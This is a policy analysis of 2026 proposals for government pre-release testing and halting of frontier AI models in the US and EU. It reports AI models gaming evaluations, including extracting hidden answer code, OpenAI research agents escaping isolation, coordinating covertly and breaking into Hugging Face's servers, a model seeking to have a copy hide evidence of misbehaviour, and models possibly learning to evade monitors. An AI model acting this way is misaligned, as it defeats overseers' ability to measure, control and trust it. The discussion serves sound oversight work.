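In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of work by a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated repeatedly, in one task by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested the same way, and its time-horizon estimate depended on how it counted those attempts.

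| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours | not stated |

If a law blocked any model with a time horizon above 30 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass by METR's standard method and fail by the other two. Even the standard estimate has an interval that extends past the limit. It is hard to choose between the methods on principle, because a model that cheats has not done the task, but one that can break into its own test has shown a skill that a safety regulator should care about. Lawmakers could allow for this uncertainty by setting the limit well below the level they consider dangerous. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for developers to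 build in safety margins of this kind.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, but it still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, because the other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested it was not far ahead of its rivals. That judgement seems sensible, but it relied partly on scores that OpenAI had supplied. A confidentiality agreement also gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions that drew on private information. METR said OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but it warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

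UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time. Staff read the records of each test by hand before publishing a result, and they worry that faster launches will leave outside testers too little time to do this.

### Test scores and real harm

Even an accurate score may be a poor guide to what people can do with a model. By 2025 the best models outperformed experts on written biology tests, raising fears that they would help amateurs make viruses. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this concern in a laboratory.

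Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and split them at random. One group of 77 could use the internet and any frontier model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks both groups worked on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. No one taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

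Four people in the group with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the other group. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn to handle cells more easily by watching someone do it.

The models may have helped even though the trial could not show it. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range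 from 0.74 to 2.62. They also warned against treating the result as a worst case, because their volunteers were beginners, 40 per cent of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work, and better models have appeared since.

The trial is still good evidence that a high score on a written test can be a false alarm, at least about the danger from beginners. But regulators will keep relying on written tests because trials like this one take so long. The laboratory work took nearly twice the 30 days in the American order, and Hong and colleagues published their results about six months later. Waiting for evidence this good before each launch would delay every model for most of a year.

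### Harm before any release

The attack on Hugging Face is the clearest example so far of harm that a test before release comes too late to prevent.

In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. It had cut many of the agents off from the internet and from one another. They got around both restrictions and began leaving each other messages on an internal service for installing software. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not grasp its significance. Staff repaired the service, which wiped the messages, and restarted the company's hacking tests.

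Within days the agents had rebuilt their message board. One test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. Agents that were stuck began looking for answers on other companies' systems. They broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and obtained some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not realise that its agents were responsible until 20 July.

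A test tied to a launch date would not have covered the model that did most of the damage, because it was a secret research model with no launch date. Such models are not unusual. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer to the public.

OpenAI had also left out protections it gives its customers. When it later repeated the hacking test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring the agents' written reasoning, but had not turned it on for these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too generous, because OpenAI improved the monitor after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

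Outsiders could not easily check this account. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The early warnings fell outside that period, but OpenAI's own technical report covered them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from that report that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them.

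METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how little an outside tester may learn about a company's internal systems. METR was reassured that OpenAI monitored its internal deployments extensively and had shared some worrying incidents, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR published this on 26 June, the same day that, according to OpenAI's later timeline, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to the internal software service. METR could judge only the monitoring OpenAI had shown it and had no way to find the gaps.

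A government could require a test before a company uses a new model internally, but this would not have prevented the July attack, which began during testing. Rules on isolating models, monitoring them and reporting incidents would have been more relevant. These rules would have to apply from the start of training, because that is when the agents began exchanging messages.

### Changes after release

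A test applies to one version of a model with particular tools. A developer can update the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or connect it to email, a payment system or a company's private files. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that tests may omit the tools, users and permissions that determine how a model behaves in practice, and that a developer may later grant permissions with which a safeguard was never tested.

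Testers might find that an assistant with no internet access sometimes follows instructions hidden in a document. At worst, it then writes a misleading summary. If the developer later lets the assistant send emails, a hidden instruction could make it forward a customer's files to a stranger. The old test result is still accurate because the model has not changed, but customers can learn little from it about their risk.

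Some bills in Congress propose retesting models at fixed intervals. Neither that nor retesting after every significant change would cover every product, because customers build their own tools around a model, and the developer may know nothing about them.

Open-weight models are the hardest case. If testers find a serious flaw in ChatGPT after release, OpenAI can repair it or withdraw the product. A developer can't do that with a model whose parameters are already on thousands of private computers. Anyone who has the parameters can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and the *International AI Safety Report* describes fundamental limits to how well a developer can protect such a model. Testing whether the model refuses is therefore of little use, and testers need to find out what it can do once the refusals are removed.

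This makes a test before release more valuable for open-weight models than for others, because it is the last chance to prevent harm. It also makes a mistaken pass more harmful. A developer can act earlier by removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The *International AI Safety Report* describes this approach as useful but imperfect, partly because developers misjudge what to remove.

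### Whether imperfect tests can support a rule

A test that misses 30 of 100 dangerous models still finds 70 that companies might otherwise have released. Defenders of testing usually reply to critics that a government should combine several imperfect measures. In the invented example, a second test that works differently and also catches 70 per cent would find 21 of the 30 that the first one missed. Monitoring after release might catch some of the remaining 9. The second test would also wrongly flag about 90 more harmless models.

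This works only if the measures fail for different reasons. If a model passes the first test because it recognises that it is being tested, it may pass the second for the same reason, and the second test may then find none of the 30. Monitoring has a similar weakness. METR warned that if future models misbehave much less often, they may have learned to evade detection, and that a traditional pre-release test cannot determine whether they have without deep access to the company's internal systems.

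O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends keeping models' reasoning readable by people, setting standard terms of access for outside evaluators, and strengthening safeguards after release. Investigating accidents would also help, by giving testers real failures to look for in the next model. METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. It wants independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

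Test results are also more useful when they determine which safeguards a model needs, instead of only whether it can be released. In 2025 several developers added protections as a precaution because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Under such a rule, uncertainty leads to more protection, and a false alarm costs the developer some money and annoys some users but does not cancel a launch. This option is largely unavailable for open-weight models, so the regulator must either allow the release or block it.

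The more serious objection is that a weak test can do harm if people trust it too much. In the example, the test prevents harm from 70 of the 100 dangerous models. If companies relaxed their monitoring after passing, and this made each of the 30 missed models more than about 3.3 times as damaging, the public would be worse off than with no test. This could happen if a pass protected a company from lawsuits, or if customers saw a government seal and stopped taking precautions.

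The evidence supports using tests as a source of information, but not treating a pass as a certificate of safety. If a model fails, a government can reasonably make the developer add safeguards, accept further tests or delay the launch. If it passes, the developer should keep all its other duties, including monitoring, incident reporting and liability for harm. Altman's 2023 proposal that a model must pass certain tests before release is compatible with this, provided that passing is a minimum condition and is not presented as proof of safety.

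## Who may stop a release

In the United States, the developer still decides whether to release a model that does badly in a test. OpenAI and Anthropic both published plans for changing the law in June 2026. OpenAI wanted government testers only to advise the developer, while Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block a model. In October, Anthropic was circulating a draft bill that would leave the decision to a judge. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, would leave it to the commerce secretary.

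The table compares these plans with the rules and agreements that already exist.

| Design | Who tests | Compulsory? | Time limit | Who can block | On what finding | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2026 | Federal agencies | No | Up to 30 days | Nobody | None | None |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Yes, once CAISI has the capacity | Set by law; the developer may release if CAISI misses it | Nobody | None | None |
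| Anthropic's draft bill | The developer and registered private evaluators | Yes | Evaluators report an imminent danger within 72 hours | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn in damage | The judge rules before any halt |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private evaluators, for the very largest developers | Yes | A report at least every six months | The commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk, with similar figures | A hearing in the department, then a federal court |
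| EU AI Act | The developer; the European Commission may also test | Yes, for the most capable models | None before release | The European Commission | Serious concern about a systemic risk | The EU's courts |
| California, New York and Illinois | The developer | Disclosure is | None before release | Nobody | None | None |
| White House accord | The company and an auditor it hires | No | None before release | Nobody | None | None |

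### OpenAI's blueprint

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI asks Congress to turn what the laws of California, New York and Illinois have in common into a national law, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Large developers would have to publish safety plans, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers, hire an independent auditor every year and secure the weights of unreleased models.

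Under the blueprint, Congress would first make CAISI a permanent agency with its own funding, quicker hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough expertise and staff, the law would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. The law would also define when a later version needs a new evaluation.

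CAISI could recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by Congress because of limited staff, hardware or another constraint, the developer could release the model without penalty. With the federal framework in place, Congress would override state laws on the same frontier risks.

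This would still be a large change from voluntary access, partly because the public would learn what the testers had found. CAISI-certified organisations would separately assess models in internal use, which Altman's 2023 licence proposal left out. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. A lab that released a model because CAISI was late could therefore sell it to the public but might have to wait to sell it to federal agencies.

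On 18 June the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision commentary. Khan (2026) argues in it that the duty binds developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. If the agency falls behind, developers get permission by default, and it is most likely to fall behind when several labs are launching at once. Khan also points out that a developer may release the model even if CAISI finishes on time and warns against it. The remaining penalties are bad publicity and lawsuits, which cannot undo a catastrophe.

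Suppose, to use invented numbers, that CAISI has two teams, that an evaluation takes a team 30 days, and that the law allows 30 days. If three labs submit models in the same week, CAISI can start on only two of them, and the third goes on sale untested a month later. This could happen even though CAISI could test 24 models a year and Khan counts only roughly five frontier labs. A lab that feared a bad result would have a reason to submit in a busy week or to answer CAISI's questions slowly. Congress could pause the 30-day limit while CAISI waits for the developer, but the blueprint does not mention this.

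Khan would either fund CAISI to match its workload or change what happens when it is late, for instance by giving it an extension with an end date. Such an extension seems the better default because it avoids both automatic approval and indefinite delay. The November House bill has the same weakness as OpenAI's plan.

Khan also worries that Congress might override state laws before a replacement is ready. Congress can override them in a sentence, while methods for testing the worst risks will take years to develop, so California's working law could disappear with nothing in its place. OpenAI partly addresses this by putting the override after the federal framework, but it does not say how anyone would judge that the framework was complete. Khan does grant that OpenAI's design has a respectable purpose, which is to avoid putting a single government censor between a company and its customers.

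### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June. It would apply to developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. An independent evaluator would then examine the models and publish its own view of the risk.

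Anthropic thought there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter dangerous models, but it was unsure how to do this and offered a range of options. In one, a government agency could act if the developer had not done the required reports or evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result, if the evaluator had too little time or access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then fine the developer, forbid it to deploy more models until it had corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

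Officials could act on the first three failures without having to prove that a model is dangerous. For example, if a lab gave its evaluator two days and no access to the unprotected version, the agency could act on that alone. This would also address rushed testing, which OpenAI's plan does not cover.

Anthropic also listed ways to restrain the agency. Congress could make it go to court for every remedy, with temporary emergency measures that would end unless a judge upheld them. Congress could forbid the agency to rely on its own opinion of the risk. It could also require the agency to treat equally capable models alike, so that officials could not favour one company over another.

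### The stop in June 2026

Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that, on the day the framework appeared, Amodei called for compulsory testing by a qualified third party. He wanted the government to be able to block models that posed unacceptable risks. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*, he also wanted safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Two days after his call, Anthropic had to withdraw its best models.

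Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June it cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, and it gave US export controls as the reason. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

Congress wrote export-control law to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, and the law is poorly suited to regulating AI releases. A company that serves customers over the internet cannot easily tell which of them are foreign citizens, so an export control can end up blocking access for everyone. The Commerce Department can impose such a control by sending a letter to a single company, as it did in 2022 with Nvidia's AI chips. Congress has also exempted export controls from most of the usual rules on public notice and court review.

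The stop came ten days after Trump signed the executive order that ruled out compulsory licensing. The classified benchmark the order called for was not due until August. Outsiders therefore had no published standard to check the decision against, and no set procedure specified when officials had to decide or where Anthropic could appeal.

The administration had already clashed with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk" and trying to bar federal agencies and contractors from dealing with it. Raul (2026), in *Trump’s Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law*, called this a violation of the company's constitutional rights, though Raul had signed a court brief on Anthropic's side. This history does not show that the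 June order was a punishment, and the danger may have been real, since Anthropic had itself kept a model of this class from the public that spring. But without published criteria, nobody outside the government could tell whether the order was a precaution or a reprisal.

OpenAI soon faced similar but milder pressure. Newsday (2026) reported that, at the administration's request, the company temporarily limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers. Within a few weeks, officials had held back new models from both leading labs, although Congress had never passed a law on when they could do so.

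### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the power extends to training and internal use as well as release.

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order on the developer. The developer first gets a chance to respond and to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to allow it.
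2. The order takes effect at once. It can stop the model entirely or only for certain customers, uses or versions without particular safeguards.
3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary, or an officer chosen by the secretary, must decide within 30 days of the request, and the department has to show adequate evidence.
4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. To continue the halt, the secretary must by then issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it on a new finding.
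5. The developer can now go to the federal district court in Washington, which can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the court decides otherwise.

A company could lose 45 days of sales before any judge looked at the evidence, because the bill lets courts hear only constitutional claims until there is a final order. The June 2026 halt lasted less than three weeks, well within that period. Under the bill, though, the secretary would have had to tell Anthropic what the danger was, state what would end the order, and notify Congress within three days. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could be imprisoned for up to 10 years.

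The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or a model that evades control. The bill defines "imminent" broadly, as "present or impending", and a risk can be present long before anyone is hurt. Under a literal reading, the secretary could act on a strong test result without showing that someone was about to use the model.

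If the department has published methods for judging such risks, the secretary would have to apply them before issuing a final order. But the bill does not require the department to publish any, so a future order could have the same main fault as the June order. The secretary would also have to consult a new under secretary for AI security, but could overrule that official.

To prevent another improvised halt, the bill forbids every federal official, including the president, to restrict a model by any other means because of imminent catastrophic risk, and lets developers sue if one does. The ban may be easier to evade than it looks, because it depends on the reason for the restriction and officials could give a different one, such as keeping a model from a foreign government.

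The bill's other weakness is that it requires no government test before a release. Private evaluators, licensed by the department, would assess developers that in the past three years have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. They would report at least every six months and would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The under secretary could order an extra assessment when a model changed significantly. Without such an order, a lab could launch two or three models between reports, and the secretary might learn of a danger only after the public had the model. OpenAI's blueprint would add a government test before release, but without the power to act on the result.

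An order would also do little about an open-weight model that was already released. It covers modified versions, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. Anyone else who had downloaded the model could keep using it.

One provision resembles the "licensing or registration" that Altman requested in 2023. Under it, a large developer could not build or run a frontier model without filing a yearly disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, but includes no information about whether its models are safe.

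### Anthropic's draft bill

In October Politico reported that Anthropic was showing lawmakers its own draft bill. The draft uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, which come from California's law. The risk must be imminent and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that has evaded its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to shut a model down, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, and no other agency could halt one. Anthropic had lost its two best models to an export-control order, so it had an obvious interest in that last rule.

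The reported draft is narrower than the framework it came from. Automated research was one of the four dangers in June, but the draft does not list it as a reason to halt a release. In June Anthropic had also suggested that an agency might forbid new releases because an evaluator had too little time or access. The draft allows a block only for an imminent danger.

That could make the power very hard to use before a release. UK AISI's tests showed that GPT-6.2 Astra, without its safeguards, could take over a difficult simulated network every time. A judge might accept this as proof of what the model can do but still ask for evidence that someone was about to attack a real network with it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents the labs have recently disclosed caused widespread deaths or damage above $1 billion. A power to block a release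 should depend on future risk rather than past harm, but judges would probably want some connection between the two.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had done, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. He also called it "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* said the draft represented the proposals in the June framework.

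The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Yeni Şafak saw this as a contradiction, because Anthropic had said in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Strictly, the two positions are compatible, since Anthropic would be replacing the state laws with a federal one. But in June Anthropic had also said that the federal law must match or exceed the strongest measures in its framework, and a bill that allows a model to be stopped only in an emergency would probably not meet that condition.

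### What would happen to state laws

All three American plans involve preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. The dispute over preemption has delayed legislation as much as any disagreement about testing.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Khan calculates that the draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, roughly ten times its present budget. Within two weeks, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter against the freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*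 (2026). One of them, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act turned one part of that draft into a bill. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and evaluations, and incident reporting. The second area includes any requirement to get approval before a release or to hand over a model for testing. The bill would therefore prevent California from creating its own pre-release test, even though it does not create a federal one.

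On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would make federal law a minimum and let more protective state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that she had not yet released the full text. The revision would remove the worst effect of the original clause, but also much of what the industry hoped to gain from the bill. At the panel Keith covered, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said companies need a single standard they can follow in all 50 states.

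None of these plans was law in early December 2026. The House had referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees when its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further step by early September. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. In November, Baker Botts described Anthropic's text as an early, private draft. OpenAI's blueprint is a policy paper that a legislator would have to turn into a bill. The Democrats taking over both chambers have not settled who will handle AI. Lau and colleagues reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

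### Europe, the states and the White House accord

The European Union has the broadest power to stop a model of any government discussed here, but it does not require a government test before release. Under its AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training used more than 10^25 operations, must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can require the developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises serious concern about it, and can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

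The Commission can therefore act without an emergency or an estimate of likely deaths. But it will usually act after a model is on sale, and it can protect only the European market. A lab that disliked a decision could withdraw from Europe and continue elsewhere.

California, New York and Illinois do not require a government test before release either. Under their disclosure laws, a developer that follows its published plan may release a model that state officials think is dangerous. The state can penalise the developer for concealing information or for failing to follow the plan.

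The White House accord of September 2026 is even less demanding and does not require the companies to show a model to the government before launch.

### Whether anyone should have a veto

The main argument for a veto is that a company can ignore an advisory test. The known record is fairly good so far, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both fixed flaws that government testers found. But those fixes required little sacrifice. Advice would matter most when testers wanted a lab to give up a launch days before a rival's. The lab would then have a strong incentive to find the evidence unconvincing.

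Defenders of advisory tests reply that publicity puts real pressure on developers, and OpenAI's plan would require a developer to publish the warning and its reasons for going ahead. That is probably enough for most harms, but it is not enough for an open-weight model that can help make a pathogen, because nobody could recall the model after its release.

A government can use a veto for purposes unrelated to safety, and it may not have to issue an order to do so. An official who can delay a launch can hint that approval would come sooner if the company helped with something else. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and weapons shows what an administration might ask for. Court review offers little protection against this kind of pressure, because a company that gives in has no order to challenge. Rules that treat all developers alike would help somewhat. So would a duty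 to publish every finding, because outsiders could then see whether officials had passed one lab's model and held up a similar one.

Delay is a danger mainly where a company needs permission in advance. Under the licence Altman proposed in 2023, an agency could block a model by doing nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft, the model is released unless someone acts, so officials must give written reasons to stop it. But a slow or timid agency would let a dangerous model through.

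The other objection is that tests wrongly flag some harmless models. A short halt followed by a second test would reduce the harm from these mistakes. In the earlier example of 2,000 hypothetical models, a first test flagged 70 dangerous models and 95 harmless ones. If the government halted all 165 for a few weeks and retested them with a different method that was equally accurate and made independent errors, 49 of the dangerous models would fail again but only about 5 of the harmless ones. Roughly nine in ten of the models facing a long block would then be dangerous. However, 90 harmless models would lose a few weeks of sales, and 21 dangerous ones would go back on the market.

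The government can stop a release without a legal veto, although opponents of a veto often assume it cannot. In June 2026, officials did so by using export controls against one lab and making a request to another, without a published test or a deadline. Those methods would remain if no veto were created, and they are more open to political abuse than a veto that requires written grounds and review by a judge.

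The case for a limited power to stop a release therefore seems stronger than the case for none. A sensible version would combine OpenAI's compulsory test with a power for officials to halt a release at once. The halt would end within two or three weeks unless a judge extended it. Anthropic's June framework includes a similar arrangement among its options. The judge would need a standard to apply, but none of the American plans of 2026 contains a list of the tests a model must pass, which Senator Kennedy asked Altman for in 2023.

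## What testing costs in money and delay

A government test takes money and time even when the model passes. The testers need staff and computing power, the developer has to wait, users go without the model in the meantime, and competitors whose models aren't tested may gain an advantage. Partial figures exist for the testers' resources and the developer's delay, but there appears to be no published estimate of the loss to users or the advantage to competitors, so both sides argue about those largely by analogy.

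### Staff and computing

The budgets of government testers give a rough upper limit on the cost of a test. UK AISI has £66 million a year and tested 30 models between 2023 and 2025, or 15 a year. If it had spent its whole present budget on testing, each test would have cost about £4.4 million. The true figure must be lower, because the institute also does a good deal of research. CAISI has $10 million a year and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, less than two years after its first agreements with labs. That is about $500,000 each, though some were probably small.

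Neither figure includes the developer's own costs. Its engineers have to set up secure access, prepare a version without safeguards and answer the testers' questions, and no lab has said what this costs. OpenAI did disclose that it used 700,000 GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to attack GPT-5.6 in search of weaknesses (Fortune, 2026). At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that is $2.1 million.

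These are small sums for the largest labs. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to hire evaluators only if they had spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, and a $5 million test is 0.05 per cent of that. Skilled testers are scarcer than money, and a longer review keeps them busy for longer. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, notes that labs once released six models within three months. At that pace, if one team stays with each model throughout its review, 90-day reviews would need six teams and 30-day reviews would need two.

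### The dispute over 14, 30 and 90 days

In May 2026 the White House drafted an order that would have let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the leaked text. The draft made this access voluntary and ruled out compulsory licensing in the same words as the order Trump eventually signed, although The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* later described the 90 days as mandatory.

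Some AI companies wanted a shorter period, such as 14 days, according to *White House Postpones Executive Order On A.I*, a CNN report by Gold and Holmes that relied on unnamed sources. A later CNN story, carried by the television station KVIA, said the companies' reason was that AI models develop so quickly. Neither report named the companies.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

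David Sacks, until recently President Trump's AI adviser, had lobbied him against the order. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reports three arguments against it: companies were already cooperating, a review could slow innovation and help China, and a voluntary scheme might one day become compulsory. Semafor reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also helped persuade the White House, while OpenAI supported the order. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who said Trump "just hates regulation". Sources also told Politico that too few chief executives could attend. All these accounts rely on unnamed people, several of whom presumably had taken a side.

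Days before the planned signing, Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, and more than 60 other conservatives had urged the president to go further and make testing compulsory. Chief of Staff Susie Wiles worked with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to revive the order, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Trump signed it on 2 June with a 30-day limit. Altman said it "gets the balance right", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*.

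The shorter limit addressed the companies' complaint about time but did little to ease Sacks's fear that a voluntary review would become compulsory. Within a month, the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, which gave his fear some support. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first such request before a launch. But the framework that the order called for did not yet exist, so the episode better fits Frazier and Rozenshtein's warning in May that, without an order, the government would get access through back channels on terms set case by case.

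### What the extra days would buy

Judging by UK AISI's three tiers of testing, 14 days might be enough only for the light, automated tests. Thirty days would usually allow time for the standard tests as well, and 90 days for a short trial with human volunteers.

A longer test is worth the delay if it catches enough additional dangerous models. The hypothetical release described earlier is worth $3 billion to society and has a 2 per cent chance of causing a $200 billion disaster, and each week of delay costs society $0.15 billion. Suppose a 30-day test catches 70 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. Extending it to 90 days would cost society another $1.29 billion. Even a perfect test would be worth only $1.33 billion more than the 30-day one, so the extra 60 days would have to remove nearly every error to be worth the cost. Extending a test from 14 days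 to 30 is much easier to justify, because it costs $0.34 billion and breaks even if testers catch about 9 more of every 100 dangerous models.

The answer changes if the disaster would cost $2 trillion, which is possible for a pandemic. The extra 60 days of testing are then worth the cost even if they remove only about a ninth of the errors. A single time limit for every model is therefore a poor design. It would be better to give every model a short test, and a longer one to any that does alarmingly well on biology.

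### The wait compared with a lead

Ninety days is a long time in the AI industry. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of what models can do. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model led for about seven weeks.

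Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The table gives each proposed wait as a share of those lags.

| Wait | Median time in the lead (7 weeks) | Open-weight lag (4 months) | Chinese lag (7 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
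| 14 days | 29% | 11% | 7% |
| 30 days | 61% | 25% | 14% |
| 90 days | 184% | 74% | 42% |

If one lab waits 30 days and its competitors don't, a typical seven-week lead shrinks to less than three weeks. If it waits 90 days, a competitor will typically have overtaken its model before anyone can buy it. A model that was no longer the best would still sell well, so the lab would lose less revenue than the lost lead suggests. But the companies that asked for 14 days were responding to a real problem.

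Most of that loss disappears if every lab has to wait. Each model then arrives 30 days late, but so does its replacement, so each still leads for about seven weeks. The delay doesn't build up from one model to the next, so after ten releases the public is still 30 days behind where it would have been, not 300. This assumes that labs continue their research during the wait, which they mostly can because they use new models internally before release. They would still collect revenue later and wait longer to learn how customers use a model.

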